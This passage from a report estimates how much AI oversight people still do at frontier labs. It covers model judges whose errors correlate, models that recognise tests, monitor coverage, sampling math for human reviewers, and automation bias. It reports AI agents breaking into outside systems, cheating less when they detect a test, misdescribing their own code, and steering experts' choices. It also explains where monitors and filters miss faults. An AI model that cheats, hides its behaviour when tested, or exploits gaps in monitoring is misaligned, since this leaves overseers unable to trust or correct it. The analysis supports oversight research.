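| Read working agents' transcripts (safety staff) | No estimate | No estimate | 0.00002–0.0003% | Fair |
| Read code before it is merged | No estimate | No estimate | 10–65% | Poor |
| Approve some actions in a Claude Code session | Not yet launched | 55–80% | 5–50% | Poor (good for 2025) |
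| Decide on releases | 100% | 100% | 100% | Good |

The rows on transcripts, code and Claude Code cover only Anthropic and its customers. The 100% for release decisions in 2023 is inferred from the lack of any sign that a lab let a model decide. Outside review has no row because METR's hours don't measure how much of the work its models did.

Only first-round grades and Claude Code approvals have a late-2026 range that doesn't overlap with an earlier one, and the ranges for first-round grades just touch at 10%. The other rows may also have changed, even though their ranges overlap. The human share of attacks in tests, for example, could have stayed level only if it was between 20% and 72% throughout, which is possible but would be surprising given how much labs have invested in automated attackers.

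### When a lab doesn't state who did the work

A lab's documents often leave part of the work unexplained. The method used earlier for unclear passages, which assumes first that people did none of the unexplained work and then that they did all of it, also works for counts of items. If H is the work that people did, M the work that models did and U the unexplained work, then:

lowest share = H / (H + M + U)

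highest share = (H + U) / (H + M + U)

In the earlier example, 12 of 40 passages were unclear, so the estimate ranged from 25% to 55%. The 30-point gap is the share of passages that were unclear, which is also how much the lab could narrow the range by publishing more.

Sometimes the total is missing too. Pistillo and colleagues used Anthropic's flag rate to estimate a low and a high total for its transcripts. If even that is impossible, the range is 0–100%, and it is more honest to enter "no estimate".

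These limits can hide a real change between two years. Suppose people are known to have done 40% of the grading in one year and 20% in the next, with 30% unexplained both times. The ranges for the human share, 40–70% and 20–50%, overlap. But if people did the same proportion of the unexplained work in both years, the human share fell by 20 points. Anyone who assumes this needs a reason, because a lab may have automated the work it doesn't describe.

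### Why a single average misleads

Averaging the rows into a single share of oversight done by people gives a result that depends almost entirely on the weights. The example below uses one figure from within each late-2026 range and two sets of weights. The volume weights roughly follow the number of items, so a week of agent transcripts outweighs everything else. The influence weights are one person's guess at how much each kind of work affects what a lab does.

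| What people do | Human share | Volume weight | Influence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write attacks for tests | 30% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Give first-round grades | 2% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Write scenarios and criteria | 75% | About 0% | 30% |
| Read agents' transcripts | 0.0001% | 99% | 10% |
| Decide on releases | 100% | About 0% | 40% |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.2%** | **66%** |

Both averages are correct, but they are not much use for spotting a problem. If the lab stopped all human grading, the influence-weighted average would fall by only 0.2 points.

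An average can also fall when no row has changed. Suppose people grade 50% of test answers and read 1% of agent transcripts, and the lab has 100 of each. People handle 51 of the 200 items, so the average is about 26%. If the number of transcripts then grows to 9,900 and both percentages stay the same, the average drops to 1.5%. Anyone who publishes an average should therefore publish the weights and the separate rows with it.

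### Fewer people or more machines

A falling human share can mean that people are doing less or that models are doing more. Suppose people and models each spend 1,000 hours a year on some kind of oversight, so the human share is 50%. If the models' hours rise to 99,000 and people still work 1,000, the share falls to 1%. The share would also fall to about 1% if the models stayed at 1,000 hours and the lab cut human work to 10 hours.

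An estimator can't tell the two causes apart from the share alone, and has to compare the change in human hours with the change in machine hours. Human hours stayed level in the first case while machine hours grew 99-fold, and in the second case human hours fell by 99% while machine hours stayed level. The share would also have ended at 1% if human hours had doubled and machine hours had grown 198-fold.

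The evidence suggests that machines do more red-teaming than before, while people may well be doing as much as they used to. Anthropic's crowdworkers spent at most 3,900 hours attacking a model in 2022, and the guess for one model in 2026 is 1,000 to 5,000 hours of human work. Public contests have also produced hundreds of thousands of human attacks.

The evidence on training is more mixed. Labs paid the labelling company Mercor much more in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that human hours rose overall. But people spend a growing part of that time writing rubrics, and at least one Google contractor dismissed raters whose work was apparently helping to train an automatic replacement. People may therefore be judging fewer answers even though they are working more hours.

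The number of scores Anthropic's automated judge gave in tests grew about 2.6-fold between April and September 2026. The list of mostly handwritten scenarios nearly doubled, so people probably did more writing too. Labs don't publish how many hours people spend grading, so we don't know whether that time has fallen since 2022.

The growth in machine effort is easiest to see in agents' everyday work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents' working hours at Anthropic first exceeded those of employees in March 2026. This happened even though, according to Tencent Technology's *Anthropic Publishes an Internal Employment Report* (2026), the company tripled in size over the past year and its number of technical jobs kept growing. Managing agents also rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. However,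 these figures cover the whole company and don't show how many people work on safety review.

The share of code that people review may be falling for two reasons. Engineers merge far more code than they did in 2024, which would reduce the share even if people reviewed as much as before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also describes frontier labs as moving away from human code review, which would mean that people are reviewing less. There are no published figures for reviewing hours to confirm whether they are.

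The clearest case of people doing less oversight is the approval of agents' actions. When Claude Code switched its default to auto mode, a model took over checks that many users had been making by hand. Release decisions have not shifted from people to models, since a few senior people still make them.

### What pushes the human share down

One cause is that people are now the slowest part of much of the work. In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues found that Claude sessions at Anthropic spent about 80% of their elapsed time waiting for a person.

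Pistillo and colleagues connect this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps left unimproved limit how much faster a whole process can get. Suppose a session lasts 10 hours, with 2 hours of agent work and 8 hours of waiting. Doubling the agent's speed saves 1 hour. Halving the waiting time saves 4, so the session finishes 1.7 times as fast. Removing the other 4 hours of waiting then cuts the session from 6 hours to 2, making it three times as fast. As a company removes human steps, the remaining ones each take up a larger share of the session, so removing them looks more worthwhile.

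The 80% figure measures how long sessions wait for people. It doesn't mean that people do 80% of the work, or that they are idle. An employee who divides the day equally among five sessions could leave each one waiting 80% of the time without taking a break. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't matter, the waiting may do very little harm. The figure also covers staff work in general, so it doesn't measure how long safety reviews delay work.

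The volume of output is a stronger reason to expect less human reading. Hochstein takes these figures from a chart in the same study, which assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

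An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of this output. Much of it never becomes merged code, so people could still be reading a larger share of the code itself. But staff have to either skim the output or have another model read it, and some already do the latter. Hochstein's examples from the study include an agent that sorts requests from other agents and an agent that reviews another's output.

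Researchers have long worried that models will produce work people can't understand. According to *Comprehension Audits*, the amount of work is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before that happens. This matters for the trend because a lab can run out of time to review work even if its staff could understand every line.

Competition adds to the pressure to cut human review. A company that keeps a slow human check while its rivals drop theirs may fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A lab that believes this has a reason to cut human review even if its staff would prefer to keep it.

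### What could raise it again

Governments could require more human involvement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The requirement applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring rather than to a lab's own tests, but legislators could write a similar one for frontier development. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over AI. Those powers would add human decisions at critical moments but no routine reading.

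A legal requirement can also raise the measured human share without adding much real oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of material stays above what reviewers can handle. If a law required one person to approve 1,000 outputs in an eight-hour day, the human share of approvals would be 100%, but each output would get only about 29 seconds of review.

Incidents could raise or lower the human share of oversight. After agents from several labs broke into outside systems in 2026, the companies had good reason to assign more people to review. But Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can review 50 a week, so clearing them would take 100 weeks. The company could move staff from other work, but it might also let agents stop suspect runs or remove access themselves, which would lower the human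 share further.

Slower releases would increase human oversight of some kinds of work more than others. Suppose experts have a month to review a new model and read 500 of its 50,000 test transcripts. With two months, they could read 1,000, raising the share from 1% to 2%. The extra month wouldn't change the share of everyday agent transcripts that people read, because the agents would keep producing more. A slowdown that also limited internal agents would affect both shares. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic expects its own measurements of AI research to shift if labs coordinate on slowing down.

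Embedded evaluators add human hours, but too few to change the totals much. METR's six-person team could work 240 hours a week, or about 0.005% of the 5 million hours that Anthropic's agents might work in that time. Such teams could noticeably raise the human share only in small, important categories, such as investigations of serious incidents.

### Why extending the line is unsafe

The table has at most three points in each row, and most are wide ranges. Suppose the human share of first-round test grades was 15% in mid-2025 and 5% in late 2026, both within the ranges. A straight line through those points reaches zero about nine months later and then goes negative, which is impossible. If the share instead keeps falling to a third of its previous level every 18 months, it will be 1.7% in mid-2028. Two points aren't enough to tell which pattern is right, or whether either one is.

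Some changes also happen all at once. The share of Claude Code sessions with manual approval depends heavily on a default setting, which Anthropic has changed and could change back. People have made all release decisions for years, but we can't use that record to predict when a lab might let a model make one.

The growth in machine effort could slow as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which progress stalls because bigger models bring smaller gains, or because energy and chips run short, though the company considers this unlikely. If it happened, the human share might level off without anyone deciding to protect it.

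Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to remove people from AI research entirely between 2027 and 2028. That forecast partly reflects the companies' own plans, which investors, regulators or staff could still change.

Any forecast should project human and machine hours separately, because they can change for different reasons. If people keep working 1,000 hours and the models' 99,000 hours double every year, the human share will be about 0.1% after three years. If a regulator instead required at least one human hour for every 20 machine hours, the share couldn't fall below about 4.8%, but the lab would need 4,950 human hours in the first year and nearly 40,000 three years later.

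## Whether model reviewers miss what people would catch

A falling human share makes oversight worse if models miss problems that people would have caught. On routine checks against a clear standard, models often do about as well as people and can cover far more material. Their main weakness is that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model catches fewer of the first one's errors than you would expect from its accuracy.

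### What models do better

The biggest advantage of model reviewers is that they can read far more than people can. OpenAI runs a monitor on everything that GPT-6 Astra does with tools for outside customers, which no team of people could read in full, although this uses a lot of computing power. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of the bad transcripts it reads and a careful person catches 95%, but the monitor reads everything and the person reads 1%. Out of 1,000 bad transcripts, the monitor would find 600 and the person about 10.

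Coverage still depends on which transcripts the lab gives the model, as Anthropic learned when its first search for break-ins by Claude missed a set of them. Anthropic reports that a later, much wider search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude read only the transcripts that a simpler scan had picked out, so it would have missed any incident that lacked the signs the scan looked for. Outside tests in 2026 also found gaps in labs' monitoring.

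Models are also fast and cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models make the same 5,003 judgements about material that people had already rated. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, took about 14 minutes and cost less than $2. Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, took 29 seconds and cost about 6 cents. A person spending one minute on each judgement would need about 83 hours.

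On some tasks, models catch more than people do. GPT-Red broke far more attack scenarios than human contestants, and OpenAI's grader for factual errors tended to find more real errors than the people who checked it. In a smaller example from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, and assumed the grader was faulty because Fable's explanations were so convincing. peralice then looked more closely and found that Fable had misdescribed the numbers in its own code and that the grader had been right to flag the runs.

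### How closely model graders agree with people

How often models agree with people depends heavily on the kind of judgement. Some of Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria were simple checks, such as whether a student's chemistry answer mentioned a required point. On chemistry answers and HealthBench replies, three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek matched the human verdict 70% to 80% of the time.

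The three models did much worse at rating essays by English learners on a scale, giving exactly the same rating as people 14% to 30% of the time. An individual rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 51% of the time. The models mostly rated the essays too low. They worked from a rewritten rubric rather than the raters' own instructions, so they may have missed some unwritten conventions about how strict to be. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, also reached 51% in one format, so the task isn't beyond all models.

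Exact match rates can be misleading. On one set of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same ratings matched people's ratings 60% of the time, more often than any of the three language models did. On another set, the three models matched people's ratings 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 55% for individual raters, but a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68% of the time.

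A fairer measure is weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table compares the average agreement among four models (the three language models and Jev) with their agreement with people:

| Material | Models with each other | Models with people's average rating | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
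| Single chatbot replies | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Answers to readers' questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot replies about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot replies in character | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On four of the six kinds of material, the models agreed with the average human rating more closely than a single person agreed with the average of the others. The comparison slightly favors the models, because their average included one more rating, but it is still good evidence that they can replace a typical rater on such tasks.

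The models also agreed with each other more than with people on every kind of material. This could be because the models share mistakes, because the human ratings are noisy, or because the models share a stricter standard. Telling these explanations apart requires a closer look at the models' errors.

### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their mistakes tend to fall on the same transcripts, they miss more:

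share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of bad transcripts that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 bad transcripts, 55 get past both reviewers, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

A worse reviewer can therefore sometimes be more useful than a better one. If the second reviewer is a person who misses 30% of bad transcripts, but independently of the model, the pair misses only 3%. Even a person who missed 55%, again independently, would add as much as the second model. This advantage shrinks as people and models miss more of the same transcripts. For the person who misses 30%, it is gone once the correlation with the model's errors reaches about 0.18. A lab could estimate that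 correlation by planting known faults and recording which ones the model and the person each missed.

Among models, the correlation is high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

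independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, adding more judges would never produce more than about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine judges with independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

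Many of these sentences are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer could be a reasonable minority view. But Kohli found a similar correlation (0.44) on a test of preferences between two answers, where the correct choice was much clearer.

Kohli also estimates that a panel of people is worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. This is the most direct evidence here for keeping people involved, but it is probably biased in their favor. Kohli had no record of which person gave which label, so the estimate draws ten labels at random for each pair of sentences, which removes any tendency of particular people to share blind spots. People also set the standard of correctness in this test, so the models could not get credit for noticing something that most people had missed.

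Kohli's panel included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are old by late 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem in newer ones. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. They also calculated that passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model would improve on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the best possible cut-off for "uncertain". Using each company's more expensive model as the second judge didn't solve the problem.

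### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier studies found that model judges tend to prefer longer answers and answers in certain positions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that people sometimes have these biases too. In Kohli's preference test, all nine models still favoured the first answer after being explicitly told not to. A lab can cancel out most of the order bias by judging each pair twice with the answers swapped. Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better.

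Favouring similar models is a more serious problem for oversight. If a judge and the model it is grading would both answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the judge will mark that answer as correct. With the error rates in the earlier example, a judge would pass 55 of another model's 100 wrong answers, assuming the two models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

To measure this, Goel and colleagues first needed a way to tell similar models from models that are merely both accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on whether they are right or wrong in 82% of cases by chance (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they actually agree in 91% of cases, they have covered half of the remaining distance to perfect agreement:

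similarity = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The full measure, CAPA, works the same way but also accounts for each model's confidence and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

They then had 9 models judge the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 exam-style questions. The judges had to decide whether each answer was right without seeing the correct one. The tested models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which gave a separate measure of their accuracy and their similarity to each judge.

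Model judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate. Adjusting for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen model in the study marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

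Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. People would probably also exceed 33%, because some wrong answers are more tempting, but that wouldn't explain why more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

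These studies are limited evidence about labs' graders because they found correlations in multiple-choice tests, and Goel's judges were much weaker than those labs use now. The effect of similarity was also smaller for the larger judges. Goel's judges had only their own knowledge, whereas a lab's grader usually has a rubric.

Evidence of favouritism in newer models is mixed. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself as a judge, while Mythos 5.1 was slightly lenient when told that Claude had written a transcript. Telling a judge who wrote something is a good test for favouritism, but it doesn't detect blind spots that the judge shares with the author, which affect the score even when the judge doesn't know who the author is.

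Choosing a judge from a rival company may help less than expected. In Kohli's study, two models from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than two models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge can't make a test accurate if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. This can happen when a model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is in a test. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. The measured cheating rate will be 5% if it recognises half of the tests, and 1% if it recognises 90% of them. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

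Automated tests are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness because models invent so much of the situation. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, for example, any unrealistic pattern in the investigator model's behaviour can appear in thousands of sessions. People can write unconvincing tests too, and a person reading a transcript of a simulated session sees the same unrepresentative behaviour as a model judge. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to rely less on simulations and more on records of real work, whether people or models read them.

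Anthropic's latest system card suggests that the problem is growing. According to cheema, awareness of being tested appeared to shape Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Without an estimate of how this awareness affected behavior, it is unclear whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test or took a risk because it thought nothing was real.

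The second possibility also matters outside tests. In the incidents where Claude broke into real systems, its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

In one experiment, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the figures come from one artificial task. Still, they show why a low cheating rate in a test the model can recognise is weak evidence of honesty.

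Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. In 2025, it chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often said that it was being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could apparently distinguish most tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Its August risk report was more cautious, listing among the limitations of its argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

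For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at length. This figure may not measure the same thing as Anthropic's 43%, which comes from a different test.

Monitoring real work avoids part of this problem but has others. OpenAI found that its monitors were worse at detecting misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that monitors that saw only the model's actions did better than before, so the decline was in what monitors could learn from the model's written reasoning. Action-only monitors can still work if models stop revealing their intentions, but they may detect some problems only after the model has acted.

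### When models do the safety research

The most difficult case is alignment research, where the work is to find out whether the next model will behave as its developers intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that handing this work to AI agents could fail even if none of them is trying to sabotage it. All four work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

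Some research tasks have no clear measure of success, and people are also systematically bad at judging them. For example, an agent can measure how often a model lies in an experiment, but someone still has to decide what that implies about a more powerful model in a situation that nobody can safely test. If people reward agents for research that looks convincing, the agents will learn to produce it, and the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that human reviewers don't notice.

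Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the tested model can see the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Reviewers can easily correct this mistake once they spot it, but later research may rest on arguments no person can follow.

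The other danger comes from combining results. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being wrong, that chance is at least 5%. Agents built on the same model are likely to share such assumptions, and the assumptions are harder to find when there are many studies.

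In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake. In this case, a lab might discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

The argument depends on different human checks as automation advances. At first, agents run experiments and look for misbehaviour, while people choose the goals, decide whether the tests are representative and weigh the evidence as a whole. People could still make all of those judgements while working only 1% of the hours. Later, agents would make many of them, and people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. Bowkis and colleagues warn that flawed research could pass even extensive human checks, so requiring more people to approve it wouldn't be enough. They want better ways to break hard judgements into parts that people can check reliably, and better evidence about when training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

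In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful but sets three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research well enough, they must either prevent scheming or get good work from models despite it, and they must provide enough time, data, staff and computing power.

Carlsmith is optimistic mainly because work can start with research that experiments or mathematics can check. Agents could do a lot of that research and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) partly supports the first step. In the study, automated researchers worked on ten alignment failures that existing benchmarks or auditing tools could measure, and their results were compared with those of 28 experienced human researchers. The paper acknowledges that the results may not extend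 to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

Human checks still matter in Carlsmith's plan, but people don't have to approve every step. They could review research as agents produce it and step in only when they find a problem. They could also study how the agents behave on tasks people can check, and use the results to decide how far to trust them on harder ones. For example, if people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they could train a model on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2. Success would be some evidence that it can also handle level 3.

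The disagreement is largely about how strong that evidence is. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly confirm that good performance carried over to level 3, because people can't judge the answers there. The approach also fails if a model identifies the tasks people can check and deliberately behaves well only on those, so Carlsmith makes detecting and preventing scheming central to the plan.

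## How well the remaining human reviewers can do their work

A small team of reviewers can discover that a common problem exists, but it will miss most cases of it. The team's effectiveness depends mainly on which transcripts it receives and whether its members judge them independently.

### What 50 transcripts can reveal

Suppose one transcript in a thousand contains a fault, and reviewers read 50 transcripts a week, about as many as Anthropic's safety staff do. If they pick the 50 at random, the chance of including at least one faulty transcript is:

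1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 4.9%

At that rate, they would wait about 20 weeks on average to see their first fault. Now let a filter pick the 50, and suppose one in ten of the transcripts it picks is faulty:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^50 ≈ 99.5%

The reviewers do the same amount of reading in both cases, but the second figure applies only to faults the filter detects. If half of the faulty transcripts show agents deleting files without permission and half show them quietly biasing experiments, a filter that detects only deletions could send reviewers five deletions a week and never a biased experiment. The reviewers would keep finding faults and might reasonably think the system was working.

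Finding one fault is also much easier than finding them all. In a week with 50 million transcripts, 50,000 would be faulty, and the filtered sample would contain about five. From those five, the lab could learn that its agents delete files, and a fix could then prevent thousands of other cases. But the sample would be inadequate if a single case could do serious damage, because almost all the faulty transcripts would be outside it.

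Reading transcripts at random can reveal faults that the filter doesn't recognise, and it is practical for fairly common faults. A random sample of about 3,000 transcripts has a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs in one transcript in a thousand. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 500 hours, or a week's work for 12 or 13 people. Finding a one-in-a-million fault with the same probability would take about 3 million transcripts and about 250 people working for a year. Small random samples are also weak evidence of safety. If 50 random transcripts contain no faults, reviewers can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 6%.

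### From an agent's mistake to a person who notices it

A transcript has to pass through several steps before a person can notice a fault in it. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how well the whole sequence works, and one way to calculate this is:

share caught = coverage × monitor's catch rate × chance of selection × human catch rate

Coverage is the share of faulty transcripts that the monitor reads at all, and the chance of selection is the share of correctly flagged transcripts that reach a person. In a hypothetical lab, the monitor reads 95% of faulty transcripts and flags 90% of those. Filters pass 80% of the correct flags to people, who recognise the fault in 90% of the transcripts they read:

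0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.62

The lab misses 38% of the faults, although no single step misses more than 20%. With perfect human reviewers it would still miss 32%, and with filters that passed on every correct flag it would miss 23%.

The chance of selection could be far lower in practice. Anthropic's safety staff read about 50 of every 100,000 flags. If the filters chose those 50 at random, the chance of selection would be 0.05%, and a system with the other three rates above would catch about 0.04% of faults. The filters presumably do much better than chance, but without a published figure for how much better, the share of faults Anthropic catches can't be estimated with this formula.

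Faults that recur are easier to catch. If the same fault occurs ten times and the hypothetical lab has an independent 62% chance of catching it each time, the chance of missing it all ten times is only about 1 in 14,000. But the chances aren't really independent, because a monitor that misses a fault the first time will probably miss it the tenth time too.

### When experts adopt the agent's view

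The human catch rate depends on people forming their own judgement of what they read. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial from Anthropic, suggests that they often don't when an agent has already expressed a view. Fifty people experienced in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing invented data from a farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for farms.

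On the way, they made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
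| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |

These choices can change the answer. Suppose one large farm grows 90% of the crop and gains 5% from the programme, while nine small farms gain nothing. The average gain is 4.5% if farms are weighted by production, but 0.5% if every farm counts equally. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, so the weighting alone could determine the programme's future.

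A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They would have produced the same result by letting the agent decide in 72% of cases and ignoring it in the other 28%, agreeing with it by chance in half of those.

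Some participants probably had no opinion to give up. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when they had taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

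The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. The agent's preference for expanding or ending the programme shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, but with only 50 participants the shift could be due to chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests an agent can steer a conclusion through the earlier choices even if people resist its direct advice.

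A supervisor would have learned little of this from the participants' accounts. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were assigned.

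The 86% may not hold for safety reviewers. The agent had instructions to take sides, the trial used only one task, and the participants didn't know farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial doesn't show how often people would approve something clearly wrong.

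The agent may have prevented mistakes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. A lab that banned agents to protect its staff's independence could get worse analysis.

The finding matters most when a lab treats human sign-off as a second opinion. Agents have preferences even without hidden instructions. An agent assigned no preferences still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If three employees review the same evidence with the same agent, their agreement may be closer to one opinion than to three independent ones. Safety staff also face choices with more than one defensible answer, such as whether to judge a model by its average score or its worst behaviour.

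A lab could measure this effect among its own reviewers. At Anthropic, people read flagged transcripts after a model has summarised them. The company could show a randomly chosen half of its reviewers the summary first, and ask the others to record a verdict before seeing it. The difference between the two groups' verdicts would show how much the summary influenced their judgement. Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or give the best argument for each option.

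### Older research on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Researchers studied it long before language models, and experience doesn't reliably protect people from it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks possible cancers. With the software, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers. Six people is a small group, but the result is worrying for oversight because labs need experts most for difficult cases. If reviewers relax when a monitor raises no alarm, they become more likely to miss what the monitor misses.

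People are also poor judges of their own bias. The same article describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this influence, while the agents mostly attributed their valuations to professional judgement.

Relying on automation can also erode the skill a reviewer needs. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people get less practice. In randomised experiments published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin found that developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which is much of what a code reviewer does.

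In a 1996 experiment, Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Labs can decide whether reviewers will be asked to explain their approvals, though they can't do much about how persuasive their agents are.

### Comprehension audits

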